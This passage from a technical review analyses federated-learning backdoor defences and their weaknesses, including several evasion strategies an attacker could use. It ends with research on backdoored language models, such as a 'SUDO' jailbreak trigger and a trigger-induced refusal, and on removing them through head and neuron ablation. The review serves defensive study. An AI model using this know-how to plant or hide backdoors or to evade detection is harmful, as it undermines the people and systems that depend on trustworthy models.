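| 1 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 7.4% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 41.5% | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 42.9% | 11.5% | 1.1% |

With 13 phases, the filter had almost no effect by itself, and clipping provided most of the protection. Attacks at the low poisoning rates also failed once clipping was added. The near-perfect results therefore come from combining the filter with clipping, and they don't show that inspecting the output layer is enough to find every attacker.

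### FedGrad and its false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues designed FedGrad in 2023 to avoid running models on random inputs, a step DeepSight requires. FedGrad applies two filters to the final layer to find attackers, then uses each client's history to correct false alarms.

The soft filter runs from the first round. It subtracts the clients' average final-layer weights from each client's own and computes the cosine similarity between this difference and the average gradient. Nguyen and colleagues expect attackers to score higher because their shared goal makes them resemble one another, while honest clients with non-IID data differ. The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, averages each client's score over the rounds so far, and flags every client whose average is above 0.5 or the median, whichever is lower.

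The hard filter starts later, when honest models have become more alike. For each class, it adds up the gradients of the final-layer weights and records the bias gradient. It compares clients on these sums and divides them into two groups with k-means clustering. The server then uses a score like Krum's to pick the client most likely to be honest, and flags the group that doesn't contain this client. As described, that score compares the clients' models, not only their final layers.

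A client flagged by either filter receives a trust score of 0.25 for the round, and any other client receives 1. The server ignores a flag if the client's average trust exceeds 0.75, which means the filters have flagged that client in fewer than a third of its rounds.

On CIFAR-10, when attackers used unusual pictures of aeroplanes, FedGrad reduced attack success from 71.4% to 5.1%. Accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for plain averaging. When attackers used an added pattern instead, attack success fell from 92.6% to 2.2%, and accuracy from 76.4% to 75.5%.

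A separate test of each component showed how many honest clients the filters flagged:

| Component | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter | 95% | 36% | 48.2% |
| Hard filter | 68% | 35% | 76.0% |
| Both filters | 100% | 43% | 3.0% |
| Both, with trust scores | 100% | 30% | 2.5% |

The soft filter raises false alarms because its threshold is never above the median, so it flags at least half of the clients in every round. With ten clients, of whom 2.5 are malicious on average, it must flag an average of at least 2.5 of the 7.5 honest ones, or 33%. The reported 36% is close to this minimum. The hard filter has a similar problem, since it always divides the clients into two groups and flags one, even if every client is honest.

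Catching most attackers may not be enough to stop the backdoor. The soft filter missed only 5% of them, but the backdoor still worked nearly half the time.

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, later tested FedGrad on four image collections with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and non-IID data. Each cell gives the share of attackers caught, then the share of honest clients flagged:

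| Data | Full trigger | Split trigger | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100%, 57.4% | 99.3%, 57.2% | 45.5%, 80.2% |
| Clothing pictures | 100%, 48.4% | 100%, 48.7% | 100%, 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 71.5% | 100%, 54.2% | 1.0%, 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100%, 44.1% | 100%, 43.1% | 1.0%, 100% |

On CIFAR-10 with the full trigger, FedGrad rejected about 11 of the 16 honest clients, and accuracy was 80.9%, versus 90.3% for plain averaging. Abacha and colleagues were promoting their own defence and may have tuned FedGrad less carefully. But the false alarm rates are higher than the original 30% in every test, and the soft filter's threshold makes a high rate likely in any setting.

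When attackers used Neurotoxin, which targets weights that honest clients rarely change, FedGrad rejected nearly all honest clients and accepted nearly all attackers on both CIFAR datasets. This suggests that the hard filter separated the two groups correctly but mistook the attackers for the honest group. Similarity in the final layer can show that two groups exist without showing which one is malicious. Attack success also exceeded 99% when clients had similar data, so non-IID data alone does not explain the failure.

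On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy under Neurotoxin was 82.3%, slightly higher than with the full trigger, even though it learned almost entirely from attackers. Each of the four attackers had poisoned only 30% of its data, so together they had enough unpoisoned images to train a fairly accurate model. A server that monitored only accuracy would have missed both the backdoor and the exclusion of the honest clients.

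### Revealing parameters and necessary ones

The clothing experiments allow an unusually direct comparison between the parameters that reveal an attacker and those that a backdoor needs. Wilkerson and colleagues' network for clothing pictures and digits has 1,199,882 parameters (1,199,648 weights and 234 biases), the same total as the network in which Zhuang and colleagues found that only the weights of the first fully connected layer were critical. Replacing the output biases with clean values left the backdoor working, but reading those same biases let the server cut attack success from 100% to 0.7%.

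These results are compatible because detection requires only a reliable association between the attack and the inspected parameters. Relabelling shifts the output biases whether or not the finished backdoor depends on that shift.

Inspecting the by-product can even work better than inspecting the critical layer. The critical layer contains nearly all of the network's parameters, so comparing only that layer would hardly improve the separation. If an attacker's whole deviation were in the ten output biases, comparing only those biases would improve the separation about 346-fold by the dilution formula.

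But a malicious client could break the association by freezing the output biases during training, or by resetting them before sending its update. The swap experiments suggest that the backdoor would survive. Under the printed rule, the client would also be certain to pass in a round with ten clients and one attacker. Honest bias changes add up to zero under plain gradient descent, so an honest client's minimum is below zero and its maximum is above zero. A client whose biases don't change has the highest minimum, the lowest maximum and the smallest standard deviation. Since at most three clients can pass, the defence would strengthen the attack by raising the attacker's share of the average from a tenth to at least a third.

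Hiding is harder if the server inspects parameters that the backdoor needs. Rieger and colleagues simulated attackers who froze the whole output layer, including its weights, in the network-traffic model. Even with 90% poisoned data and up to 100,000 passes over it, the attackers' own models did not learn the backdoor. This supports inspecting the output weights as well as the biases in that network, but the result doesn't hold for every model. In the clothing network, a backdoor worked with a clean output layer, so an attacker could probably leave the entire layer unchanged.

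## Choosing which layers or weights to inspect in each round

Attackers who know that the server inspects only the output layer can leave that layer unchanged. The server can make this harder by choosing what to compare in each round, after the updates arrive. Since the attackers are unknown, the choice has to depend on something measurable across all clients, such as how much their updates to a layer differ or how important a weight seems to be. But honest clients with different data also send different updates and rely on different weights, so a rule that finds attackers can easily flag unusual honest clients too.

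### Layers on which clients disagree

FedSurrogate, which Abacha and colleagues published in May 2026, chooses layers by disagreement. For each layer ℓ, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' updates to that layer and averages the results:

d_ℓ = average over all pairs i, j of (1 − cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)), using only layer ℓ

It then divides each layer's score by the median score for the round, so a typical layer has a value of 1. The paper gives a formula for a threshold above which a layer counts as critical, but in the experiments the server instead keeps the five highest-scoring layers. Dividing by the median doesn't change which five it keeps.

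These layers are "critical" in a different sense from the backdoor-critical layers of the swap experiments, because FedSurrogate's score measures only whether clients changed a layer in different directions.

The server next joins each client's updates to the five layers into one vector and computes the cosine distances between these vectors. It then groups the clients with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME applies to whole updates. The server provisionally trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients (at least 11 of 20), and treats the other clients as suspects.

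### Five clients and three layers

A small example shows how this can succeed or fail. Suppose each layer has only two weights and the server keeps one layer instead of five. Client E is malicious, and its backdoor is in layer 2.

| Client | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| D | (0.5, 0.87) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
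| E (malicious) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The cosine distance between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) is 0.5, and between (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1. Five clients make ten pairs. In layer 1, D is 0.5 away from each of the other four, so the average distance is 2/10, or 0.2. In layer 2, E is 1 away from each of the others, so the average is 0.4. In layer 3, C and D point in the same direction but are each 0.5 away from A, B and E, so six pairs are 0.5 apart and the average is 0.3.

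The median is 0.3, and dividing the three values by it gives 0.67, 1.33 and 1. The server selects layer 2, where A, B, C and D are identical and E is far from all of them. It classifies those four as trusted and E as suspicious.

Comparing whole updates would have been less clear. Every layer's update has the same length here, so the distance between two whole updates is the average of the three layer distances. A is 0.33 from both E and D, although D is honest.

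Now suppose the attack stays the same, but C and D have more unusual data, so their updates to layer 3 become (0, 1). The average distance in layer 3 rises to 0.6, so the server selects layer 3 instead. In that layer, A, B and E send identical updates, and so do C and D. If the server trusts any group with more than half of the clients, it accepts the attacker and suspects C and D, which are honest.

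The same thing can happen with more clients, because most pairs compare two honest clients. With four attackers among 20 clients, 120 of the 190 pairs are of this kind, and only 64 compare an attacker with an honest client. If honest clients are 0.2 apart in a layer, attackers are 0.1 apart and the two groups are 0.8 apart, the layer's average distance is about 0.40. A layer in which every pair is 0.5 apart scores higher, although it can't help the server tell the groups apart. Keeping five layers makes it more likely that the useful one is among them, but the other four then add noise to the clustering.

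The server seems especially likely to inspect the output layer for the wrong reason, because that layer's updates depend so directly on each client's mix of labels.

### Correcting the first clustering

FedSurrogate has a second stage because the clustering makes mistakes in both directions. The server scores every client with the formula of FedGrad's soft filter, but on a fixed set of middle and late layers instead of the final layer:

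s = cos(w_client − w_average, g_average)

Here w_client is the client's weights in those layers, w_average is the average of all clients' weights and g_average is the average update. As in FedGrad, the server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the rounds. It moves a trusted client to the suspects if the client's score is exceptionally high, and moves a suspect to the trusted clients if the suspect's score is no higher than 0.4 or the suspects' median, whichever is lower.

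The paper describes this score as high for honest clients and low for attackers, but its rule demotes clients with high scores and reinstates those with low scores. The description is probably wrong, because attackers are expected to score high in FedGrad. Abacha and colleagues also write that the suspects' median is high under a strong attack, which makes sense only if attackers score high.

Attackers may score high here partly because they train for longer. The difference w_client − w_average equals the client's update minus the average update, so the score is positive if the client's weights moved further than average in the average direction. In the experiments, malicious clients make five passes over their data and honest clients make two. Suppose all updates point the same way, but the four attackers' updates are 2.5 times as long as those of the 16 honest clients. The average is then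 1.3 times the honest length. Before rescaling, every attacker scores 1 and every honest client scores −1, even if there is no backdoor. Real updates also differ in direction and don't grow in proportion to the number of passes, but the filter may still be detecting some of the extra training, which an attacker could avoid by making only two passes.

In the third stage, the server repairs the updates of the remaining suspects. It replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the suspect's other layers. A repaired update has a weight of 0.3 in the average, compared with 0.7 for a rescued client and 1 for a trusted one. If the server catches all four attackers and flags nobody else, the layers kept from the attackers make up about 7% of the average instead of 20%.

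This repair assumes that the backdoor depends on the replaced layers. Zhuang and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since a backdoor confined to non-critical tensors of ResNet-18 still worked nearly half the time under FLAME. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.9% when the server chose donors by cosine distance and 85.9% when it used straight-line distance. Attack success was about 1.6% in both cases.

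### What choosing layers contributes

Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate in the same experiments as FedGrad, with four attackers among 20 clients and α = 0.5. They used a small network for digits and clothing pictures and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attackers again used a full trigger, a split trigger or Neurotoxin. The seven rival defences included FLAME, FedGrad and AlignIns, a method described below. The table gives accuracy and then attack success, averaged over the three attacks, and the range of false positive rates:

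| Data | Plain averaging | FLAME | FedSurrogate | False positives, FLAME | False positives, FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2%, 99.7% | 98.9%, 0.1% | 99.1%, 0.1% | 31.9–32.0% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Clothing | 90.1%, 97.1% | 86.8%, 0.2% | 88.8%, 0.2% | 31.4–31.5% | 1.1–1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1%, 81.9% | 83.3%, 1.8% | 87.7%, 1.8% | 31.9% | 5.2–9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8%, 76.6% | 56.8%, 0.3% | 66.7%, 0.2% | 31.9% | 2.3–7.9% |

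Attack success stayed below 2.1% in all these tests. FedSurrogate caught between 98.8% and 100% of the attackers, and FLAME caught at least 99.8%. Clustering whole updates was therefore enough to find the attackers, and FedSurrogate's advantage is in keeping honest clients.

FLAME's false positive rate is suspiciously constant. If FLAME accepts exactly 11 clients, the fewest it allows, and rejects five of the 16 honest clients, the rate is 31.25%. The rate may therefore reflect the clustering rule more than the data.

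Most of FedSurrogate's improvement also seems to come from rescuing suspects rather than from choosing layers. When Abacha and colleagues lowered the cap on rescue scores from 0.4 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate rose from 3.7% to 24.7%, while the share of attackers caught stayed at 99.8%. The higher rate is not far from FLAME's 31.9%. The rescue step uses the fixed layers, not the selected ones. In a separate test of the components, rescuing suspects also gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.56 points. The 3.7% false positive rate doesn't match the 5.2% to 9.1% in the main results for the same data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Abacha and colleagues picked the cap of 0.4 from the first test, in which they knew who the attackers were, but a server wouldn't know that.

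They didn't try any number of layers other than five or compare the selected layers with five random ones. The small network has only four layers with parameters, so "five layers" must mean either five of its eight tensors or the whole network.

The paper incorrectly claims that FedSurrogate has the lowest false positive rate for every combination of data and attack. FoolsGold, an older defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, did better against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100. It flagged 1.0% of honest clients and caught 99.8% of attackers, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9% and caught 98.8%. FoolsGold did much worse elsewhere, catching only about a third of the attackers on clothing pictures.

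In further tests on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed below 2.5% with up to 100 clients. It stayed below 1.6% until attackers made up 35% of the clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. Abacha and colleagues also ran Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which confines the backdoor to critical layers. In that test, only 1.1% of triggered pictures activated the backdoor, but the false positive rate rose to 16.4%, above the headline limit of 10%.

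### Rounds without an attacker

The server selects the top five layers even if nobody is attacking, whereas the threshold formula could select none. This would be harmless if the clustering then accepted every client. But suppose all 20 clients are honest and the cluster contains only 11. The other nine become suspects, and the median rule can clear at most five of them. The server would then replace layers in the updates of at least four honest clients, a false positive rate of at least 20%.

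Abacha and colleagues included attackers in all their tests of FedSurrogate, so the tests don't show how often this would happen. Their results do suggest that FedSurrogate loses more accuracy when honest clients differ. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.9 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging when clients were similar, and 2.4 points less accurate when their data was non-IID.

### The signs of the largest changes

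A server can also choose individual weights. AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, propose, looks at the signs of the largest changes. The server first determines for each weight whether more clients raised it or lowered it. It then takes the 30% of weights that a client changed most and computes

agreement = share of these weights that the client moved in the majority's direction

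If the client's update had ten weights, the server would look at the three largest changes. If two of those three matched the majority, the client's agreement would be 0.67.

A second check measures the cosine similarity between the whole update and the current shared model. The server rejects any client whose score on either check is more than one standard deviation above or below the clients' median. It then shortens the accepted updates that exceed their median length and averages all the accepted updates.

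A limit of one standard deviation is strict. If honest values were normally distributed and nobody attacked, each check would reject about 32% of honest clients, and two independent checks would reject about 53%. The rule rejects fewer honest clients when the attackers' values stand out than when they blend in, because outliers increase the standard deviation. If four of 20 clients share a value at distance D from the other 16, the standard deviation is about 0.4D. The attackers are then 2.5 standard deviations from the median, and small differences among the honest clients hardly matter.

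Abacha and colleagues found that AlignIns caught at least 95.8% of attackers on CIFAR-100 and flagged between 6.2% and 28.9% of honest clients. On CIFAR-10, it caught about a third of attackers and flagged about 41% of honest clients.

Xu, Zhang and Hu themselves report better results. With 20 clients that had similar data, four of them malicious, average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.7% under plain averaging to 2.2%. Their tests of the separate components use an ordinary patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and show how much harder non-IID data is:

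| Components | Attack success, similar clients | Attack success, non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the largest 30% only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Whole-update check only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both, with the largest 70% | 2.2% | 61.8% |
| Both, with the largest 50% | 2.2% | 77.9% |
| Both, with the largest 30% | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, with the largest 30%, and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

With non-IID clients, the sign check failed by itself. Adding the whole-update check left attack success at 47.0%, and clipping then reduced it to 1.7%. As with DeepSight, we can't tell from the final figure whether the server identified the attackers.

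Xu, Zhang and Hu conclude from the table that concentrating on important weights helps. The smallest selection worked best, but the largest 70% worked better than the largest 50%, so results didn't improve steadily as the selection shrank. Some of the differences may be chance.

Abacha and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 87.8% on non-IID CIFAR-10 with AlignIns defending against a full trigger, far above the 1.7% here. Their attackers poisoned 30% of their data instead of 50% and trained for longer than honest clients. Either difference could contribute to the gap, as could the choice of network or settings.

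### Backdoors in unimportant weights

A server that examines only the largest changes may overlook a backdoor made of small ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and honest training changes 300 of them by 0.01 and the other 700 by 0.001. An attacker changes 100 of those 700 weights by 0.005, against the majority's direction. The largest 300 changes stay the same, so the sign agreement does not change. The update becomes only about 4% longer, so clipping hardly affects it.

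Neurotoxin plants its backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. AlignIns still kept Neurotoxin's success rate below 3% in Xu, Zhang and Hu's tests where clients had similar data. An attacker who limits which weights it changes may still change enough of the larger ones to stand out. In Abacha and colleagues' non-IID tests, Neurotoxin's success rate against AlignIns was about 93% on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% on CIFAR-100.

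Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, look at both ends of the ranking instead. Their defence, FedCPA, gives each weight an importance of

p = |change in the weight × value of the weight after training|

A weight is important by this measure if it is large and training changed it a lot, and unimportant if it is close to zero or hardly changed. For each client, the server lists the most important 1% of weights and the least important 1%. For ResNet-18, each list has about 112,000 weights.

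The server compares two clients by how much their lists overlap:

overlap = (weights on both lists) / (weights on at least one list)

If two clients' lists of 112,000 weights share 56,000, the overlap is 56,000/168,000, or one third. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.005. The server also checks whether the shared weights come in a similar order. It adds the overlap and the order score for both lists to get a similarity between 0 and 4.

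The bottom list can reveal an attacker who makes normally unimportant weights important. In the network of 1,000 weights, suppose the list has 100 entries and all honest clients agree on them. If the attacker makes 40 of these weights important, they leave its list and 40 others replace them. Its list and an honest client's then share 60 of the 140 different weights they contain between them. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.43, while the top lists still agree perfectly.

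Han and colleagues chose the most and least important weights after tracking how weights changed rank during one round of training in ResNet-18. In honest clients, weights of middling importance changed rank the most. Poisoned training changed the top and bottom of the ranking more than honest training did. They attribute this to the attack changing the weights that matter most to predictions and also using weights that were previously unused.

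A client's final score is its average similarity to the round's clients plus its similarity to the earlier shared model. The second term helps when the server happens to select many attackers in one round. The server then rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and turns each rescaled score x into a weight in the average:

ln(x / (1 − x)) + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

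The server therefore ignores clients with a rescaled score below about 0.38 and fully counts those above 0.62. Because one client always has the lowest score, the server excludes at least one client in every round, even when no one is attacking. With ten clients per round, the false positive rate in an honest round is at least 10%.

Han and colleagues tested FedCPA on non-IID data (α = 0.5) with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and ten clients taking part in each round. The trigger was a small patch of noise. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success:

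| Data | Share of the attackers' data poisoned | No defence | MultiKrum | FedCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 69.3%, 50.9% | 69.0%, 40.4% | 72.3%, 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 72.1%, 71.0% | 69.9%, 63.8% | 68.8%, 21.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80% | 38.8%, 96.1% | 36.3%, 19.0% | 38.7%, 4.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 39.5%, 96.6% | 37.1%, 74.6% | 30.1%, 43.2% |

FedCPA had the lowest attack success of the nine methods in all four cases, but it worked less well when the attackers poisoned less of their data. In that setting, it also lost more than nine points of accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 21.9% with FedCPA and 51.4% with the best rival, a reduction by a factor of about 2.3, although the paper reports a factor of three. Results on a third data set, photographs of house numbers, are not very informative because attack success was only 22.2% without any defence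 and 20.6% with FedCPA.

The bottom list mattered more than the top one. With 80% poisoning on CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 12.5% to 18.9% when Han and colleagues left out the top list, and to 36.8% when they left out the bottom one. This supports the idea that poisoned training disturbs weights that honest clients neglect. However, the attackers in these tests trained in the ordinary way and did not try to hide the backdoor in particular weights.

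An attacker who knows the rule could choose weights just above the bottom list. In the network of 1,000 weights, 600 quiet ones are outside the list of 100, so the attacker could change 100 of those and leave both lists intact. The server could respond by making the lists longer, but the defence is sensitive to their length:

| Length of each list | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of weights | 63.4% |
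| 1% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 51.6% |

Attack success without any defence was 50.9%, so lists of 0.5% or 5% were no better than doing nothing. Han and colleagues suggest that short lists contain too little evidence and that long ones include weights on which honest clients differ. A server would need to find the right length without access to the attack success rate.

### Importance reported by the clients

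AlignIns and FedCPA estimate parameter importance from the update itself. In *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues instead use diagonal Fisher information, which Ozdayi and colleagues also used to rank parameters. Computing it requires data, so each client computes it on its own examples after training and sends the result with its model.

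The server doesn't drop any weights in this method, called FDCR. It rescales each client's importance values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies every weight's change by its importance. It then measures how far each client is from the average:

V = average over weights of (client's weighted change − average weighted change)²

The largest importance value becomes 1, so a weight with a hundredth of that importance counts only a hundredth as much before squaring. A small share of the weights could therefore determine the result.

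The server groups the values of V with FINCH, a clustering method that links each client to its nearest neighbour and doesn't need the number of groups in advance. If five clients had values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.4, the server would put the first three in one group and the last two in another, and reject the group with the higher average. An honest client with rare classes might also have a high V, since both its changes and its importance values would differ from the average.

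Huang and colleagues motivate the method by comparing three malicious and seven honest clients on CIFAR-10 (α = 0.5). The importance values differed visibly between the two groups, which illustrates the idea, but ten clients are too few to estimate an error rate.

The main weakness is that attackers report their own importance values. An attacker could train a second copy of the model on clean data, compute the importance values from that copy and send them with the backdoored update. Changes to weights that matter only to the backdoor would then count for little in V. The server would still add these changes to the shared model, because it multiplies accepted changes by a factor between 1 and 1.46, even where the reported importance is zero. Huang and colleagues object to other defences because malicious clients may not follow instructions, and that objection applies to this defence too.

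Even truthfully reported importance values might not reveal a backdoor that the attacker's model has learned well. Fisher information becomes small once the model is confident, as in the earlier example of the "horse" bias. FDCR measures importance after local training, when the attacker's model may already give the chosen answer with high confidence. Fisher information also shrinks on clean examples as the model learns them, so whether the backdoor stands out depends on how quickly the model learns each kind of example.

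A related method, *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compares a model's importance values on the client's data with those on separate validation data. This gives the server a reference other than the clients, but someone has to supply the validation data.

### Comparison with a clean update

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, assign that task to an outside organisation. The organisation holds some clean data, trains the shared model on it in each round and uses the resulting update as a reference. It receives every client's update from the server and ranks the weights in each by

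importance = |u| + | |u| − m | / m

where u is the client's change to a weight and m is the median size of that change among the clients. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The organisation keeps the top 30% of the weights.

The second term usually determines the ranking, because it is a ratio while the first is a small absolute change. If a client changes a weight by 0.005 and the median is 0.001, the importance is 0.005 + 4, or 4.005. If the client changes another weight by 0.1 and the median is also 0.1, the importance is only 0.1. FL-OA therefore favors weights with unusual changes over weights with large ones. It would select the 100 quiet weights in the example above, which a ranking by size alone would miss.

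The organisation computes the cosine similarity between the selected part of each client's update and the clean update, and replaces negative values with zero. It uses the result as the client's weight in the average. It also rescales every update to the length of the clean one, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging its update. However, large changes still affect the cosine similarity more than small ones, so a backdoor made of small changes can have little effect on it even when the parameters that carry the backdoor are selected.

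In one test, Zhang and colleagues plotted the similarity between pairs of clients on CIFAR-100, using three malicious and seven honest clients. The two groups were clearly different when the plot covered only the selected weights, but not when it covered all weights. This is direct evidence that selection can make attackers easier to see, although the paper doesn't name the attack or give an error rate. Part of the effect may also come from the formula, which selects the weights on which a client departs from the median. Three honest clients with unusual data might therefore also have stood out.

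The larger experiments measure the accuracy of the shared model, not whether a trigger works. Most of them use 100 clients, half of them malicious, who send random noise, flip the signs of some changes or use a version of Neurotoxin. On CIFAR-100, keeping 30% of the weights instead of all of them changed accuracy as follows:

| Network and attack | Similar clients | α = 0.6 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
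| ResNet-18, random noise | +1.4 points | +4.2 | +3.8 |
| ResNet-18, Neurotoxin | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| ResNet-50, random noise | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| ResNet-50, Neurotoxin | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

Selection helped in 11 of the 12 cases, usually by a few points. FL-OA also changes how honest clients train, which keeps their updates more alike. These changes mattered more than selection. Removing them lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, though they may also have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attack.

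The results for Neurotoxin don't settle whether FL-OA can find backdoors in weights with small gradients. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who change only the largest 75% of weights in the shared model. Abacha and colleagues describe attackers who use the weights with the smallest recent gradients, which is closer to the original idea of Neurotoxin.

A clean reference lets FL-OA work when most clients are attackers, but the reference's quality depends on the data used to build it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with α = 0.1, the organisation had 382 pictures, about 79% of them from a single class. When every client had pictures of only two classes, accuracy fell below 60% even without an attack. Accuracy was 79.5% in the ordinary non-IID test with α = 0.1.

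The ranking still uses the clients' median. If half of the clients are malicious, the median no longer reflects honest behaviour, and the organisation may select weights because the honest clients' changes to them look unusual. The clean update can then correct the result only through how it scores those weights.

### The five rules side by side

| Method | What counts in the comparison | Who computes importance or disagreement | Clean data needed | Effect of differences between honest clients |
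|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | Five layers with the most disagreement | Server | No | Can lead the server to a layer that separates honest clients from one another |
| AlignIns | The 30% of weights with the largest changes | Server | No | Lowers agreement with the majority's signs |
| FedCPA | The most and least important 1% of weights | Server | No | Reduces the overlap between honest clients' lists |
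| FDCR | All weights, scaled by Fisher information | Each client | No | Makes both changes and importance values differ from the average |
| FL-OA | The 30% of weights with the most unusual changes | Outside organisation | Yes | Makes honest changes look unusual and less like the clean update |

All five methods need every client's complete update. FedSurrogate measures disagreement in every layer before discarding most of them, and the others need each weight's change to rank or scale it. A server that chooses afresh in each round therefore loses the privacy benefit it could get from reading only ten output biases. FDCR also requires clients to send a second list as long as the update, and FL-OA shares every update with another organisation.

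The methods don't necessarily save computation either. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, a round of FL-OA took 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for plain averaging, mainly because FL-OA sends the updates to the outside organisation. These methods can offer a less noisy comparison, but only FL-OA's and AlignIns' tests compare smaller and larger selections of weights while keeping the rest of the defence the same. FedCPA's test of list lengths comes close, but the shortest list performed worst.

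## Backdoors in language models and their adapters

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers. Language models have billions of parameters, and developers often fine-tune them by training a small adapter instead of the whole model. About half of the weight tensors were critical in the BERT layer swaps, which suggested that backdoors may be less concentrated in language models. Recent experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters test parts smaller than whole tensors.

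These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. Its attention heads first copy information between tokens, for example from a trigger at the start of a request to the end, where the model picks its next word. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

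### Switching off attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained three backdoors into Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. In the first, a certain sentence makes the model label world news as sport. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it refuse any request. In the third, the word "SUDO" makes it comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak).

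To rank the heads, they gave the model inputs without a trigger and replaced one head's output with its average output on triggered inputs. A head ranked higher the more this raised the probability of the attacker's answer. They then set the outputs of the top heads to zero and measured attack success on triggered inputs:

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
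| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The abstract claims that removing about 3% of heads reduces attack success by over 90%. This is true of only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML.

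The weak results for refusals may be due to ranking the heads by testing them one at a time. If several heads can each pass on the trigger, removing the top few still leaves others that can, just as replacing one layer can leave a backdoor intact. But *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. It disabled each head by making it attend equally to all tokens instead of deleting its output, and its backdoored models may also have differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

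Other evidence about attention is only correlational. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers give certain heads unusually consistent attention patterns. Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to detect whether an input contained the trigger, with 90% to 100% accuracy. Such classifiers would probably work on a clean model too, since the trigger is part of the text.

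Yu and colleagues had more success with a single direction in the hidden states. They added up the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads to get a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the hidden state at one layer. At the best layer, attack success fell below 5% for all three backdoors in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5 it fell to 0% for the news backdoor, 25% for refusals and 56% for the jailbreak. Vectors built from random heads had little effect.

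However, a model can still behave abnormally when its attack success rate is low. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the refusal experiments and uses another language model to judge the answers. With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the exact refusal appeared in 65% of answers to triggered requests, but the model still refused about 99% of these requests, often with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

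Subtracting the vector also looked less effective when measured by good answers. Even at the best layer, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30% of triggered requests, compared with an expected 66% without the backdoor. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%. Removing heads also harmed ordinary answers, starting with the second head in Qwen2.5. The post covers only the refusal backdoor, so the news and jailbreak results may hold up better.

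### Removing individual neurons

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later method from an overlapping team, jointly chooses which components to remove. It attaches an on/off switch to every neuron, defined as any single output of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches using 100 examples with and without the trigger. This optimization aims to make the model answer triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent, while switching off as few neurons as possible.

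The table shows attack success before and after removal, on data sets that played no part in choosing the neurons:

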